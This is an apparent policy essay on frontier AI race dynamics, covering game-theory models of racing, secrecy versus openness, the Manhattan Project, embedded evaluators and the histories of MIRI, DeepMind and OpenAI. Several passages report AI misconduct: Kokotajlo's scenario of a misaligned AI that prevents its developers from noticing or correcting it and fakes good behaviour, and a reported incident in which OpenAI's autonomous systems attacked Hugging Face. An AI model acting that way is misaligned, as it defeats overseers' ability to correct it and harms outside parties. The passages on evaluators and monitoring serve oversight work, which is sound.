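### A leader that shares and a laggard that holds back

In a model with a single round, the players cannot sustain a bargain, because neither can respond if the other cheats. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states over many rounds. In each round a state may do research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be the decisive breakthrough. The state that makes it gains in every later round, and the other loses.

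In one modeled bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes permanently.

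Whether the leader and the laggard will both accept depends on the gap between them. In one of the paper's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. A leader that is three ahead would rather not share, because it expects to win anyway. Both accept only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect", and it arises when the breakthrough is very valuable and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out.

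Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager make losing the race less harmful in the same example, no deal is possible at any gap between the leader and the laggard, because the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but this can fail where sharing technology works. A laggard that takes money falls further behind every round, until it is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and starts racing before then, so the leader never offers the money. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the agreement.

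The bargain can work even with poor monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. Both versions still allow a deal in some conditions, such as when the breakthrough is probably a long way off. A deal seems less likely if the breakthrough is close, because a laggard might win by cheating for a few months.

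Stafford and Trager took the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. The bargain supports coordination, but around a leader that still reaches advanced AI first. American AI policy currently takes the opposite approach by restricting the chips China can use.

### How many rivals are too many?

In newer models, a race is worse than no race, but the results differ on what happens as more developers join. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but past an unknown limit the AI destroys everybody. The risk depends only on the loosest developer, so any stricter developer gives up market share without making the world safer. As a result, they all match the loosest developer's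 restrictions.

Two developers are the worst case in this model. If the prize is worth a tenth as much as survival and small advantages are nearly decisive, the chance of catastrophe is 41.7% with two developers and 32% with five, because slightly loosening safety precautions is less likely to beat four rivals than one. A lone developer would be safer than two or five. This is a problem for a leader strategy that ends with two companies nearly tied, as OpenAI and Anthropic are now.

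A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a different conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources and that each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms split the pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). The two results differ because safety in the 2025 model only reduces a developer's competitive strength, while in the 2026 model it uses up scarce money and people. Frontier developers are short of chips and researchers, so the 2026 assumption seems closer to their situation.

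Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which three racing companies get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The model then estimates what would happen under other arrangements.

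| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Someone who thinks 75% is far too high can ignore the absolute figures and still find the pattern interesting. Going from three racing companies to two helps nearly as much as a common rule that delays everyone by a year. A common rule with no limit on the delay helps far more than either, but it is close to a halt, because the companies would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on making AI more capable.

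The racing companies go so fast because each counts only part of the danger it creates and keeps all the benefit of arriving early. Let *N* be the number of companies and *r* the monthly rate at which they discount the future. Under a common rule, they accept another month of delay if it reduces the total hazard (each month's risk, added up) by at least *r*. A racing company requires a reduction of

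*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *κ* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Most of it comes from the prize for being first. Gan chose *κ* so that the model would reproduce the assumed racing speed, however, so this does not independently measure how much the prize matters.

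In the models, openness can slow the race, contrary to the usual fear that it intensifies one. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This result depends on complete and immediate publication, because a delay gives the publisher a head start and secret research restores the incentive to race. Foreign rivals can also read the published findings.

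Models of the race disagree about what one careful company can achieve by slowing down alone. In the 2025 Polborn model, it achieves nothing. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a believable commitment by one firm leads its rivals to slow down as well. Gan finds that rivals may speed up or slow down depending on the size of the prize, and that one company's restraint achieves much less than the same limit on every company.

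### When rivals would slow down without a treaty

Fear of disaster might be enough to restrain companies that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, test this in a model of two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

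Let *α* be how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* how fast it shrinks with its rival's. If the hazard the firms face from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they will race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is not worthwhile even against a rival that never stops, but mutual pacing is. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A public commitment could lead them to pace by changing what they expect.

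Secrecy makes this restraint harder to maintain. If a firm's progress stays hidden for a time *L*, until it releases the model, a firm that cheats can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. In the middle range, if the largest possible hazard also stays below the upper limit, pacing survives only when *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. It will grow if the leading companies keep their best models for internal use.

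In this model, both firms know about the hazard. Real executives may disagree about it, and a company that thinks disaster is unlikely will race however dangerous its technology is. States may also care about more than profit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a huge shared danger may fail to stop a race, because states that see coming second as infinitely bad will abandon precautions to avoid it. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the choice between speeding up and holding back, and concluded that incentives will probably keep favouring speed.

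*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about states. It assumes that a state which races and wins avoids catastrophe 85% of the time, while a state that observes a moratorium is completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose two states are equally capable, and one could be certain of winning by breaking the moratorium. Racing would be worth 0.85 to that state and holding back 1 − *W*/2, so it should hold back if *W* is below 0.3. The disagreement between these papers is largely about how bad it would be to lose, which Armstrong and colleagues called enmity.

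### What the models leave out

Most of these models fix the number of competitors in advance. They therefore leave out new entrants, such as imitators who learn from the leader what is possible, or employees who are angry about a merger and leave to start a new company. This omission makes any plan to keep the field small look better than it is.

The models also include little about how anyone would enforce an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to move away from a dangerous equilibrium, but do not model such agreements. Gan assumes that the common rule binds everyone. Stafford and Trager explain why two states would keep an agreement, but a deal among several companies and governments would be harder.

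The models also leave out public pressure. Voters, employees and courts could increase the penalties for recklessness or make winning less valuable, which would reduce the danger in these models. They could also push a government to win whatever the risk. The rewards are inputs to the models, so the models cannot show which effect is more likely.

In a footnote to their result on information, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements. Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three of their cases, so a team that hides its capabilities to avoid provoking a race may make its rivals more hostile and lose more than it gains. The model cannot show how secrecy affects enmity, which is an empirical question.

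Two further omissions make the models favour a lone leader. In the 2013 model, a team can always make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, so a team with no rivals would carry no risk. But a lone team could still fail if nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. The models also include only disasters that hurt everybody, so one group's lasting dominance over the rest appears, at most, as a penalty for losing the race.

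### Which strategy the results help

The secret leader strategy calls for few developers and for secrecy, and the models support the first more than the second. Extra competitors add danger in most models, and a large lead lets the leading team take more care. But these results favour a merger or a limit on new entrants as much as they favour racing to get ahead, and Polborn's result about two rivals counts against racing ahead if one competitor remains close behind.

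Secrecy helps when skill matters more than recklessness, when small leads are decisive, or when a bitter rival doesn't realise how far behind it is. Openness helps when rivals feel little enmity or luck plays a large part, and it helps most when the parties are trying to keep an agreement. A leader therefore has some reason to hide its progress if it intends to race to the end, but a strong reason to reveal it if it hopes to slow down together with its rivals.

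The results on enmity, shared technology and common limits all favour the coordinated strategy. Its largest gain, the fall from 75% to 6% in Gan's table, also requires the most cooperation, because every company would have to keep to the rule for more than five years even though any of them could gain by breaking it.

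## Does secrecy lower the danger or raise it?

In most of the race models, a team either knows its rivals' capabilities or doesn't, but real developers can choose what to hide and from whom. One company might publish its test scores but keep its training methods private, while another might brief the government and tell the public nothing. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2013 race model, separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because each may have different effects.

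### The case for saying little

A company that announces a breakthrough gives its rivals a reason to hurry and tells them where to look. Often the most valuable fact is that a method works, since a rival that knows this can justify spending heavily to find out how. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, but hiding the method did not protect its lead for long. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same approach, so nobody knows how much time the announcement saved it.

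Some results also help attackers, such as a detailed account of which prompts got past a model's safety filters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work: the risk from malicious actors and the commercial sensitivity of some of the information. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason explains a given omission.

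Publicity can also bring interference. A government that learned of a breakthrough might take over the project, hand it to the military, or pass a hasty law that held back only the most careful company. People who think that company is the world's best hope have a reason to keep politicians uninformed. But a reckless company could use the same argument, and secrecy would hide the evidence that it was reckless.

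### How openness shortens a lead

Bostrom worries mainly that openness would narrow the gap between competitors just before the first superintelligent system is built. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier.

Suppose the leading AI developer is nine months ahead, six months because of better methods and three because of better chips. If it publishes its methods, its lead will eventually shrink to three months. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test, and that engineers can start on only once the rest of the system works. The developer could do this work within a nine-month lead, but with a three-month lead it would have to let a rival overtake it. Bostrom therefore lists the loss of "the option of pausing" among the effects of openness.

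A short lead also rules out safety measures that make an AI system less capable. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of the others can use it without being overtaken. Openness may also make safety research fall behind. Bostrom expects safety researchers to share their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research.

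However, Bostrom sees one large benefit in having several developers close together, because no single one is then likely to gain control of everything. He is less convinced that many AI systems would keep each other in check, because developers who start from the same published code may all copy the same flaw.

Bostrom favours partial openness. He thinks it is good to share safety techniques and let outsiders supervise a project's plans, but risky to share source code, scientific insights and possibly capabilities. When he wrote, the leading companies regularly published their research. They now keep most of their important methods private, so the current argument is largely about capabilities, where he was least sure.

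### What a secret AGI project might look like

Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project considers what would happen if a company built AGI and told almost nobody. He puts the usual delay before the public hears of a new capability at three to nine months, and expects it to grow once a company has AGI, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. During an intelligence explosion, the company could make years' worth of ordinary progress in those months without the public knowing.

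AGI would also make the secret easier to keep, because the company would need fewer employees, any of whom might talk. The company could read everything its AI workers wrote and erase their memories, which it can't do with human engineers. But secrecy has practical limits, because companies use public products to attract investors and staff. Kokotajlo also concedes that hiding AGI would be hard if training it required millions of conversations with customers.

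Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to have the job of making the AI safe and judging whether they have succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. This second group might also have to decide whose orders the AI should follow if the company and the government disagree, or whether to retrain a well-behaved model, at great cost, because its good behaviour could be faked.

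Kokotajlo thinks the company would bring in the White House even if its leaders had bad intentions. If they hid the project from the president, a whistleblower could alarm the government and get it shut down. But if they told the president early and asked for help keeping the technology from China, the president would probably regard a later whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would also hesitate to consult outside experts, since any of them might leak. The government would then have much the same interest in secrecy as the company.

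Kokotajlo sees two likely outcomes:

- **The AI is misaligned, and the people in charge think it is safe.** Developers can fix most failures once they notice them. But some failures lead the AI to prevent its developers from noticing or correcting it, and even one of these could be catastrophic in a system more capable than people. He expects a hurried project to produce at least a few.
- **The AI does what its developers want, and a tiny group has unmatched power.** The group could use the AI to take over the government. It could also begin with something smaller. People who had taken reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up control, and ask the AI how to avoid one.

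The first outcome depends on a small group getting the safety question wrong. A few dozen experts with full access might judge better than thousands of outsiders who see only part of the evidence. Kokotajlo replies that openness would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem. The outsiders' independence may matter even more than their number, because the inside experts would work for people who want to hear that the system is safe.

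### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo gave up his fear of openness partly because he now thinks rivals will race nearly as hard as they can whatever the leader announces. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about a secret American project through spying, so secrecy would mainly keep the American public uninformed.

His other reason is that he now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even well-meaning people who reached AGI first would be tempted to abuse their power, and he thinks there is a real alternative in which nobody gains that much power.

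Critics of the essay say the comparison with foreign spies leaves out American rivals. American companies probably spy on each other less effectively than states do. If the leading company published its best internal scores and let employees describe how they use its models, rivals would learn which research to pursue and could raise money more easily. If it also gave thousands of researchers access to the models, a competitor might obtain enough of the models' answers to train its own model.

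Anthropic evidently believes that its confidential information would help its rivals. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It has a commercial reason to say so, but its decision still suggests that competitors don't already know everything important.

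If disclosure cuts a company's lead from three months to two, the harm depends on what the company would have done with the time. The loss is serious if it would have spent all three months on safety, but minor if it would never have paused. Voluntary disclosure also passes knowledge from the most open company to everyone else, including the least careful, whereas a rule binding every company would at least make the exchange mutual.

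### Whom the Manhattan Project kept out

Kokotajlo compares a secret AGI project to the Manhattan Project, the wartime US program that built the first atomic bombs. He writes that officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Historians broadly support both claims.

General Leslie Groves directed the project. Robert Norris writes in his biography of Groves, *Racing for the Bomb* (2002), that one aim of the general's security policy was to keep out people who might interfere, including Congress. The War Department hid the project's cost in its general budget and told a handful of congressional leaders about the project in 1944, when it needed more money. Harry Truman, a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the project's plants in 1943. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, persuaded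 him to drop the matter, and Truman got a full account only in April 1945, after he became president.

In March 1945, when the Manhattan Project had cost nearly two billion dollars, James Byrnes, who ran the US war mobilisation office, warned President Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Officials who knew about the bomb therefore had a personal interest in its success, and Kokotajlo expects the same of officials who join an AGI project.

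The Soviet Union learned far more about the American bomb project than Congress did. Its spies included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied an American design, according to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. The secrecy itself was also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

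But Holloway's history also contains evidence against Kokotajlo's view that rivals will race as hard as they can regardless. Soviet leaders had known about the American project for years and kept their own project fairly small. Stalin ordered an all-out effort on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima. The end of the war had freed money and people, which explains part of the change, but a public demonstration of the bomb also seems to have moved Stalin to act when years of secret reports had not.

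Uncertainty about Germany drove much of the American work. The German army concluded early in 1942 that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and German research continued on a modest scale, as Mark Walker shows in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). The Allies did not know this until November 1944, when an American intelligence team searched German physicists' papers in Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By then the United States had spent more than two years racing a rival that had dropped out. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned that there was no German bomb, but almost everyone else carried on.

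American secrecy had the opposite effect on Germany. German physicists thought they were ahead, and some at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. If Germany had known the scale of the American effort, it might have tried harder, although it probably lacked the industry to succeed. Without good information, the Americans went on believing that their rival was close, and the Germans that theirs was behind. Today's AI companies assume that their rivals are close, so they would probably take a leader's silence as a sign of progress, as Flerov did.

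Withholding individual results may have done more good. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about signs that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its findings anyway in April, and within days German scientists wrote to their government about the possibilities. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists decided against graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the withheld measurement influenced that choice.

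Secrecy also made accidents more likely. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know what they were making, and so stored it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger and insisted that the staff learn enough of the secret to work safely.

Insiders were right about some of the judgments that only they could check and wrong about others. Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody knows whether outside reviewers would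 have caught the mistake.

### Between publishing the weights and saying nothing

Kokotajlo's proposals would keep model weights private and make most other things public. Once a company's AI reached agreed scores on certain tests, the company would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, which is a structured argument that its systems are not endangering the public, and let its employees criticise the argument without asking permission. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks the benefits outweigh this. Rivals would probably learn little from a safety case, for instance, about how to build a more capable model.

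Published risk reports already let outsiders check AI companies' arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that the risks from automated AI research were low, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected, for example, that Anthropic had relied on a survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic may still have been right about the risk, but without the report METR would have had no argument to criticise.

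Anthropic's next report, in August, shows how much can depend on wording. The company publicly described AI's boost to its research speed as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

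The difference matters because Anthropic uses such figures to decide when to take more precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Employees can fill some of the gaps, but if a researcher announces that an intelligence explosion has begun, many people will dismiss it as hype. A convincing whistleblower would need documents or model outputs, which are what a company tries hardest to protect.

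### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine models mostly just before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model might cause serious harm while only its developer is using it. The group cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, long before the final version that outsiders would normally have tested.

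METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by letting evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

Anthropic gave this access to six METR staff in October and compared them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with four organisations in November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the nonprofit Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*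 give the terms of the other two assessments.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow, pre-set categories. METR may say whether it thinks they are justified. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. |
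| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. |

For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR worked under a broader rule that let the company redact any non-public information. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected the evidence, but readers could not check most of its reasoning.

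OpenAI's programme is more restrictive than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says people should welcome the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

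Transluce's last restriction is especially important because it covers models the public can't see. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This adds some independent readers, but the public will learn only about released models.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. It recommends that assessments cover at least how a company monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts and secures them, and whether its models are aligned. All three are relevant to Kokotajlo's first outcome, in which a misaligned system fools its developers. They are less relevant to his second, because an evaluator could find that a model follows instructions perfectly without asking what its owners plan to tell it to do.

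### What the law requires

Most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) found that companies had to disclose very little about models they developed and used internally. A company that keeps its best model for its own researchers can therefore avoid much of the scrutiny that a release would bring.

California's SB 53, which took effect the same month, partly fills this gap. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to the right people inside the company, but only if their job includes managing such risks.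 It does not protect employees who go to the press.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) also name New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice among the rules that call for private periodic reports. They propose that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. Some of this could go into public documents and the rest into the private reports.

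Private reports partly address Kokotajlo's objection to secrecy. California's emergency office, which receives such reports, does not answer to the White House and has no stake in a project's success. But it receives only a summary that the developer writes of its own assessment. METR, by contrast, could question the wording of Anthropic's August report because it had read the private version.

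## What happened to the groups that set out to get there first?

Several groups have already tried to make AI safe by building it first, and the oldest of them started in 2000. Their own documents, some of which became public only because of a lawsuit, record how they thought a lead or secrecy would help them.

### The institute that stopped publishing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build an AI that could improve itself. He soon came to think that such an AI would be disastrous unless its designers gave it the right aims from the beginning. The institute turned to working out how to do that, and for years its staff hoped to build the first safe system themselves.

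By 2018 MIRI had a more modest plan to clear up the basic confusions about alignment and pass the results to whoever was about to build AGI. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of this research would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release it.

Soares feared that an insight into how to aim an AI system might also help people build a more powerful one. Nobody could tell in advance whether a new idea about alignment would do so. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of mathematics that is harmless to publish, because it tracks the rounding errors in a computer's calculations without speeding them up. Probability theory, by contrast, can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

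Soares also thought secrecy would help people think. Researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. But he expected secrecy to make recruiting harder, reduce criticism from outside scientists, and make it difficult for donors to tell whether the work deserved their money.

Two years later, Soares wrote that the new research had largely failed. The problem is hard and MIRI was small, so the research might have failed even without secrecy, but outsiders saw too little of it to say whether their criticism would have helped. The secrecy probably didn't protect much either, because AI advanced through ever larger neural networks, which were not MIRI's focus.

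In 2018 MIRI deliberately left public persuasion to others, but in 2024 it made communication and policy its top priority. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, it changed course because its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. MIRI did not say that secrecy had been a mistake. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states the aim as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide.

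By then MIRI had also helped start the race. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that MIRI ran in 2010. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

### One trusted project

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted the best AI researchers on a single team. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company on this. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working only on safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre, taking as long as they needed because they had no rivals.

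DeepMind would need more money and computing power than it could easily raise, so in 2014 it sold itself to Google. Hassabis got Google to promise never to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. A decade later Google had dropped the promise and was selling the American and Israeli militaries services that included DeepMind's AI, as Perrigo (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Hassabis denied having compromised and said the world had become much more dangerous. DeepMind also spent years negotiating for more independence. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

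DeepMind also needed other people to agree to stay out of the race, and they didn't. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it. He and the investor Reid Hoffman then attended a meeting of its safety board, listened to its plans, and backed a rival laboratory, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed. Musk did not trust Google with AGI, and Google would have owned DeepMind however careful DeepMind was.

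Five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was wartime and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Google merged DeepMind with its other big AI lab around the same time.

Hassabis now wants rules for all AI developers. In July 2026 he proposed an American-led standards body that would test frontier models up to 30 days before release, with testing voluntary at first, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In August he was handing over daily control of Google DeepMind to concentrate on the future of AGI. Google's team was also splitting up, as Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, was leaving with several top researchers to found a startup with the eventual aim of automating machine-learning research, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of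 human history is here* (2026).

### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent the kind of single project that Hassabis had in mind. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk in May 2015 that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. If it was unclear how to use the technology for the world's good, five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide.

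They were also planning a public letter about regulation, but Altman advised waiting to release it until the laboratory was running.

The competition with DeepMind began at once. On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make its recruits huge counteroffers. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

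OpenAI presented itself as open, but its founders had doubts about openness from the start. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely agreed. He argued that if AI could improve very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, he wrote, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing would attract recruits for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup".

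Within a month of the launch, at least two of the founders privately accepted much of the secret leader strategy. They did not completely hide this. In March 2016 another founder, Greg Brockman, drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine saying that giving research away might not be the best approach in the longer term.

OpenAI realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, according to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). Sutskever's plan that July called for the best AI results every year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. A nonprofit could not easily pay for that, and the founders fell out over who would control a for-profit company that could. Musk wanted to run it and own most of it. In September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that his terms would let him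 become the dictator if he chose. They admitted they had nearly let the matter go because they were thinking about their own shares. Musk left in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

OpenAI published some of these emails while Musk was suing it, so the selection isn't neutral. But the emails are better evidence of motives than the public announcements of the same years, because people have less reason to make their motives look good when they don't expect an audience.

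### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to deal with the danger of a race by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years. OpenAI also said in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because policy work and advocacy would not be enough.

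In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival that was close to building AGI and to help it instead. In the terms of the race models, this was a promise of low enmity, and a team that would be content to help the winner has little reason to cut corners. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival deserved its help, and the promise works badly when two companies are close together. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Each is close enough to trigger the other's help, but each can also reasonably expect to finish first, and the charter does not settle which of them should stop.

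OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the clause. The closest it came was in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger. Dario Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days.

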